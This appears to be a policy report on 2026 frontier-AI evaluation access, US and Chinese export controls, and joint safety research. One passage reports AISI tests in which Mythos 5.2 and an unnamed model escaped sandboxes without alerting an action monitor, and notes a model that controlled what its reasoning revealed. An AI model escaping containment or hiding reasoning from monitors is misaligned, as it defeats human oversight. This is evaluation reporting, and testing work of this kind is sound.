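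Officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. It leaves out open-weight models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

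Adam Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, has made the fullest case that "voluntary" is the wrong word. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published in Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. His article for the Center, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, bases the argument on the order of events. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI postponed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It gave the model to partners instead and told officials who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government towards general release. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved the release. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing, but argues that together the steps let officials decide when a model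 comes out and who gets it first.

The description fits GPT-5.6 well, since OpenAI waited for approval as a licence applicant would. It is harder to say how well it fits later models, because there is no public record of which ones officials reviewed, delayed or refused. There is also a legal difference, since staying out of the framework is not an offence, unlike shipping without a required licence.

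The framework's first effect on AISI could be to shorten its testing time. If a company finishes a model five weeks before its planned launch and American officials want it first for 30 days, foreign testers have five days left unless both can work at once. The framework might also stop companies from giving models to foreign governments. Conner asks whether it does, but nobody outside can answer without seeing the text. If it does, a company that turned AISI away would be keeping a promise to Washington rather than obeying an export rule, and might not be free to say so.

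Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* argues that any threshold, published or classified, should be only a first screen. Officials would still have to test for dangerous abilities and notice when later training changes what a model can do. A secret threshold also leaves foreign institutes unable to tell whether a model they want to test is one the US government has claimed first.

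On 29 September the White House published another voluntary document, the Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the White House's preferred term for AI). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The accord commits them to safety practices, but because it is voluntary, it creates no licence requirement for foreign testers.

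### Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times first reported this, and TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the newspaper's finding that comparable American organisations did get access. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist under pressure from the Trump administration. The Cabinet Office told ITPro only that AISI continued to work closely with companies "including Anthropic" (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*).

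The Financial Times described this as the first time a company had kept a major model from AISI before launch. That may be true of Anthropic, but Google told Time in 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it.

No published export rule required Anthropic to hold the model back. The June order had covered two earlier models and was no longer in force. Anthropic has not publicly explained why it held the model back, but there are at least three possible reasons. Officials may have asked it to keep the model in the United States. It may have promised something similar when it negotiated the end of the June order. Or it may have decided alone, perhaps because of the accident in AISI's tests of Mythos 5, which AISI had made public four weeks earlier.

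OpenAI's conduct that month is the best evidence that there was no general ban on sharing with Britain. The Stack reported that OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release and published the institute's independent review in the model's documentation. AISI found that the model could solve much harder problems than its predecessors without showing its reasoning, and that it had more control over what its reasoning revealed. If the framework had forbidden early access for foreign governments, it would presumably have bound OpenAI too. The government could still have made a separate request to Anthropic, whose Mythos models have fewer safeguards than its public ones.

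ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 that September after months of talks, but didn't have access to Mythos 5.1. According to eWeek, only selected American organisations could use the newer model because it could handle sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology. AISI's exclusion therefore matched a broader limit on customers, though testing institutes, unlike customers, look for dangers before release.

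AISI can still test a model after launch, but most of the value of such a test comes from doing it earlier, when the developer can fix the model's safeguards before anyone uses it. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more capacity overall than CAISI. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such decisions, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, blamed the voluntary arrangement, under which AISI cannot require developers to give it access.

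TNW said Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception if AISI got Anthropic's next major model before release. AISI did get that model, Mythos 5.2, before Anthropic launched it on 9 November. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, includes tests of a pre-release version.

AISI also could not have run these tests on the public product. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says the version AISI tested had its safeguards switched off. AISI told models to break out of simulated "sandboxes", closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused,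 which were 64 percent of its total. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

The same report covers a model that AISI calls DERWENT, the newest it had tested, which escaped unnoticed in 32 percent of its attempts. AISI has not named the developer, which was evidently willing to let the institute test the model and publish a score, but not under the model's own name. The foreign evaluator therefore had access to a model that its readers were not told the name of.

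Anthropic refused AISI access in September and restored it by November, without giving a public reason for either decision. This doesn't support McBride's prediction of a steady retreat, but it does show that the arrangement gives AISI little protection.

### Evidence that Anthropic kept out of print

An evaluator may get all the data it asks for but not be allowed to publish it. METR, a non-profit in California that measures what AI models can do, got access to Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that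 it could help other developers move faster.

Export law did not require those redactions, because publishing the evidence would have taken it outside the EAR. The redactions were the same for METR's American and foreign readers, so they were not based on nationality.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair. Anyone who worries that AI is advancing too fast should hesitate to publish details that could speed it up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and a reader can't tell how much each motive mattered. A government institute in London or Tokyo has to either trust METR's estimate or ask Anthropic for the same access METR had in order to check it.

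### What Congress might change

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer, compares them. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Their main provisions concern American officials and companies, so they would affect foreign evaluators mostly indirectly.

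Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and would probably disturb existing arrangements least. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Its effect on AISI would largely depend on whether giving the institute access to an unfinished model counted as a release. If it did, AISI would have to wait until American officials had finished their review, and would lose the weeks in which its advice is most useful.

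The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would see far more than anyone testing from London, and AISI might depend on what they chose to share. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. AISI's accident with Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations, so a liable developer might insist on watching similar tests, or refuse to give AISI access to a version without safeguards. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

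Conner wants Congress to attach conditions to any power to restrict a model, including mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court. These conditions could help foreign institutes, even though they wouldn't be parties to any court case, because they would at least learn that the government had ordered a restriction and why. That is more than AISI knows about Mythos 5.1.

The Remote Access Security Act, a House bill to license remote use of controlled items, could matter more to a tester abroad than any of the three. Closed models are not listed as controlled items, so the bill would change nothing for AISI when it took effect. But if BIS later listed them, a British tester who queried an American model could need a licence as well as the company's consent, even if no files were transferred.

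## Working with Chinese researchers, 2019–2026

American export law does not forbid research with Chinese colleagues in general. After the usual checks, a US safety lab can send unlisted code to a university in Shanghai without a licence, much as it could to one in London, unless the Shanghai university is on BIS's Entity List. Two scientific bodies have nevertheless excluded Chinese researchers whom the law allowed them to work with. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on its own AI technology, so a joint project may soon have to satisfy both governments.

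### What the Entity List covers

The Entity List names companies, universities, institutes and some individuals that American officials consider a risk to national security or foreign policy. A committee from several departments, including Commerce, State and Defense, adds names by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove them. Each entry states which items need a licence. For most Chinese AI organisations on the list, everything subject to the EAR needs one, including software that isn't on the control list and that other people in China could receive without a licence. Licence exceptions normally don't apply.

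BIS has listed Chinese AI developers since October 2019, when it named SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its GLM models. Two months later it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute whose annual conference has hosted well-known Western safety researchers.

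A lab may also have to find out who owns its partner. In autumn 2025 the United States extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed ones, according to *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2025), a trade bulletin from 深圳市商务发展促进中心 in Shenzhen. BIS suspended that rule for one year in November 2025, so a lab should check whether it applies again. In June 2026 the Commerce Department held off adding more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list, according to the same bulletin.

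The list restricts only what people supply to a listed organisation. An American researcher can download Z.ai's published weights, look for flaws in the model and publish what she finds, and Z.ai's staff can read her paper like anyone else. She can also speak at BAAI's conference, because material presented at an open conference counts as published.

Helping a listed developer privately is harder. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make one of Z.ai's GLM models explain how to produce a nerve agent, and doesn't publish her attack code because it is dangerous. The unpublished code is subject to the EAR, so she would need a licence to send it to Z.ai to help the company fix the model. BIS would probably refuse, even though the EAR would let her publish the same code. BIS dealt with a similar problem soon after it listed Huawei in 2019, by allowing researchers to tell the company about security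 flaws in its equipment. Anyone who wants to warn another listed developer should check whether its entry has a comparable exception.

### IEEE and Huawei, 2019

BIS added the Chinese phone and network equipment maker Huawei to its Entity List on 16 May 2019. Later that month IEEE, a US-based engineering society with more than 400,000 members, told its journal editors to stop using Huawei employees as peer reviewers. Reviewers see manuscripts before publication, and IEEE worried that sending these to Huawei employees would mean sharing technology that now needed a licence. Huawei's staff could still join IEEE, submit papers and attend its conferences.

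Chinese scientists objected. Zhang Haixia, a professor at Peking University, resigned from the boards of two IEEE journals, and the China Computer Federation suspended its work with IEEE's communications society. IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June, after the Commerce Department clarified how the rules applied to IEEE's publishing.

The listing probably never required the ban, because the EAR already let authors send manuscripts awaiting publication to foreign reviewers. IEEE's caution is understandable, since it had only days to interpret the listing and could have faced penalties for a mistake. Reading the rule too strictly lost IEEE some goodwill in China but carried no risk of penalties.

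### The NeurIPS handbook, March 2026

NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, made a different mistake seven years later. In its 2026 handbook, published on 23 March, it refused peer review, editing and publication to institutions under US sanctions. The Transmitter reported that the handbook linked to a Treasury Department search tool that covers more organisations than NeurIPS had to exclude. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) found dozens of Chinese organisations in the tool's database, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk.

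NeurIPS must follow the shorter list, the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals. Americans may not provide services to anyone on it, and NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* counts peer review as a service. The Entity List restricts goods, software and technology, so a listing there doesn't by itself stop a conference from reviewing a paper. The corrected eligibility page still wrongly puts the Treasury's sanctions office in the State Department, which suggests that the people who run conferences are unfamiliar with these rules.

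On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation for technology professionals, said it would stop paying for members to attend NeurIPS. NeurIPS reversed its policy the same day, Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its legal team and apologised.

Even after the apology, CAST kept its decision not to count NeurIPS 2026 papers when it assesses scientists' work. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared it would look "politically incorrect" and damage their careers. NeurIPS had much to lose, because China had overtaken the United States in papers presented there in 2025. But The Wire China's interviews took place before the submission deadline in May, so they don't show how many papers the conference lost.

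### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Twenty-three concern AI, in four groups: large models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps), computing clusters and information processing. The ministries excluded technology already in the public domain through open-source releases or academic papers. They accepted comments until 15 November.

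That August, Webster had argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the government wanted both openness and control but had not decided how to balance them. The draft gives a partial answer. In the ministry's explanation, reprinted in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), officials said they wanted to prevent loss of control and improper spread while protecting normal exchange, and denied targeting any country.

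The restrictions would cover a large model's weights, its checkpoints (copies saved during training), its source code and the know-how for training it. According to 南风窗, a Chinese magazine, a model comes under them if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, the same number as in the repealed American control;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
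- its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

The second condition can cover a model that falls far short of the first. For example, a model might have two trillion parameters but use only 50 billion of them on each token. Training it on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 9 percent of the threshold. The third condition doesn't depend on size. A small model could enter the top ten because of a clever training method, then leave it a month later when competitors release better models.

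Openness matters more than size for foreign researchers. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters, according to the magazine 南风窗, but only ERNIE is closed. DeepSeek has also published the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten. The magazine expects the draft to have no real effect on the open models, so anyone abroad could keep downloading and studying them.

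The draft would also ban some exports outright. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists among the banned items the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. Technology for generating and varying malicious code with AI would also be banned. Technology for finding software flaws with AI would only be restricted, so exporting it would need a licence.

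The ban could cover an automated exploit-writing system even if a safety team built it only to test whether a model can hack. Unlike the international rules on hacking tools, the ministry's explanation mentions no exemption for defensive research.

### Registration before the rules are final

Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology in the draft catalogue has had to register first with the Ministry of Commerce, even if the export had already begun. This duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Exporters must register when they transfer ownership to someone abroad, license technology for use abroad, or come under a foreign owner or controller. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

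The emphasis on ownership reflects the case of Manus, a Chinese-founded company that makes AI agents. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to be bought by Meta. China forbade the purchase in April 2026. The new notice's registration requirement mainly targets deals of this kind. The registration form has a field for the expected value of the export, which a scientist sending a checkpoint to a co-author may be unable to give.

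The duty could still affect research. A lab that lends weights to a foreign institute under a licence agreement is licensing technology for use abroad. An open-source licence also grants rights to people abroad, so a developer about to publish a restricted model for the first time would be wise to register. In *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (China Money Network, 2026), Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics stressed that most controls of this kind are not bans. Nine days after the notice, state media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax could take their models abroad (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). That suggests officials do not want to stop ordinary business.

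### The four acts of sharing from Beijing

Suppose the ministries have adopted the draft unchanged, and a safety lab in Beijing has borrowed the unpublished weights of a closed Chinese model with more than two trillion parameters. A German postdoc works in the lab. An institute in Singapore wants the weights, an evaluator in London wants to test the model remotely, and the lab has a paper to publish.

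The postdoc can probably work on the weights without a licence. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 谢 and 黄 (2026) report a ministry spokesperson's statement that the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. A foreigner who opens a file in Beijing doesn't move it abroad unless she takes a copy home. China's Export Control Law of 2020 has something like a deemed-export rule, since it covers supplying controlled items to foreign people and organisations, but officials keep a separate list of items under that law.

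Sending the weights to Singapore would be an export that needs a licence. The lab might get one automatically, because the ministry promises nearly immediate approval for joint research that uses overseas resources, but simply handing over the file might not count. If the developer trained the model on data that China classes as "core", the lab could not send the weights at all. An American lab in the same position would not need a licence for an unlisted closed model.

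The evaluator in London needs no licence to question the model. The ministry doesn't count access through an API, an app or a website as an export, even for restricted models, whereas the American order of June 2026 did. The lab should still be careful about moving the model itself, because running it on a server abroad is an export. A developer that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

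The controls don't cover the paper once it is public, but it is less clear whether they cover its first release. A developer who wants to publish restricted AI technology as open source qualifies for an automatic licence but still has to apply for it. The ministry doesn't mention a similar licence for a paper that reveals restricted training know-how for the first time. A paper that reports only how often the model misbehaves should cause no difficulty.

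A different Chinese rule applies if the model finds unknown software flaws during testing. Since September 2021, China has barred people in the country from sharing details of undisclosed flaws in network products with anyone abroad except the product's supplier. The lab could warn an American software company about a flaw in its product but could not send the details to the evaluator in London.

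### What happened to joint papers

Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years. According to The Wire China, she found that Chinese–American collaboration in AI research peaked in 2019 and that the share of joint papers has since fallen. She describes two clusters forming, one around each country.

The date fits several explanations. BIS listed Huawei in May 2019 and the first group of AI companies that October. But the Justice Department had already begun the China Initiative in November 2018. This programme against economic espionage mainly investigated scholars of Chinese heritage. In 2020 the pandemic stopped most travel, and President Trump barred many graduate students with links to Chinese military research. The share of joint papers can also fall for a harmless reason, since Chinese scientists now write many more papers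 without foreign help.

The trend may have been different in AI safety. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, counted the foreign co-authors of American safety researchers. China passed Britain as the largest source in 2017 and stayed first in their data, which exclude the incomplete years 2023 and 2024. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. China could have stayed first even as the number of joint papers fell, so these figures don't contradict Zhang's.

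Studies that compare groups of scientists can provide better evidence about causes. Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues (2024) examined the National Institutes of Health's investigations of foreign influence, which began in 2018. They followed more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021 and compared those who had worked with Chinese co-authors to those who had worked with co-authors from other countries. The output of those with Chinese co-authors fell relative to that of the other group, especially when influential papers counted for more. The comparison accounts for changes that affected all international research, but it concerns medical funding and investigations, not export controls on AI.

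The number of Chinese students coming to the United States also fell. Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues (2024) found that between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme. They attributed the change to political tension in general. A computer science professor at an American public university told The Wire China that he now struggles to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

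None of these studies separates the effects of export controls from those of visas, funding rules and investigations. A better test would compare Chinese universities, before and after BIS listed them, with similar unlisted universities. Even then, researchers would have to account for other pressures against working with the same universities. In August 2026, for example, the Pentagon told 30 American universities to audit their work with foreign institutions on its own list, according to the Shenzhen bulletin. A university that ends such a partnership may be doing so to protect its grants rather than to comply with export controls.

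### Safety topics that rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues consider four ways that cooperation could harm the country that shares. It could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more than the sharer, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to sabotage the work or misuse shared resources. They apply these tests to four areas:

| Area | Main danger | A safer form of cooperation |
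|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI, such as how much computing a developer used | Inspectors learn about hardware and its weaknesses, or one side plants a back door | Develop the tools in the open and offer rewards for finding flaws |
| Shared protocols, such as standards for reporting AI incidents | A government bends the standard to its own advantage | Write down methods that both sides already know |
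| Infrastructure, such as shared computers and testing software | A partner uses it to build stronger models | Share general testing frameworks |
| Evaluations | Methods for drawing out a model's best performance also help to improve it | Test for false or biased content, or study what makes a test reliable |

They judge the first two areas easier than the others but don't advise against any of the four. They ranked the areas by judgement and did not measure how much any past project had helped a rival. They also didn't rate interpretability or methods for training models to behave well, which make up much of safety research.

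Training methods raise the hardest problem because the same technique can make a model both safer and more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This can teach the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes it better at following instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. Evaluation has also led to more capable models. Testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some products.

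There is still a good argument for sharing methods that prevent disasters. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that rivals have an incentive to spread solutions to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It compares this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because an alignment method may make a model more useful to an army, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. American officials could also explain the early locks without revealing how the weapons worked.

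Scientists from several countries have accepted a narrower version of the argument. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) names verification, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas where rivals could benefit from working together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps that list and compares such work to Boeing and Airbus sharing aviation safety information. Some methods are already converging without joint projects. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an assessment that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk tests have moved closer to those in the United States and Britain.

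Export law doesn't follow these judgements about risk. Verification looks like one of the safer subjects, but a study of AI chips may need unpublished design data, which an American company usually needs a licence to share with a Chinese recipient. A private note on how to defeat a model's safeguards could do more damage, yet a lab could normally send it to an unlisted Chinese university without a licence.

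Work on technical standards is the joint research that fits best with both governments' rules. Since 2022 BIS has allowed Americans to share much unlisted technology with organisations on the Entity List for standards work. China's draft offers automatic licences for taking part in international standards work. A group writing a common format for reporting AI incidents could therefore include researchers from Chinese companies on the Entity List, as long as it shared only technology that BIS allows.

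The autumn talks between the US and Chinese governments seem to have settled nothing about research exchange. After President Xi's visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and to start discussions on AI, China Money Network reported. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Neither announcement changed the Entity List or exempted safety research from either country's controls.
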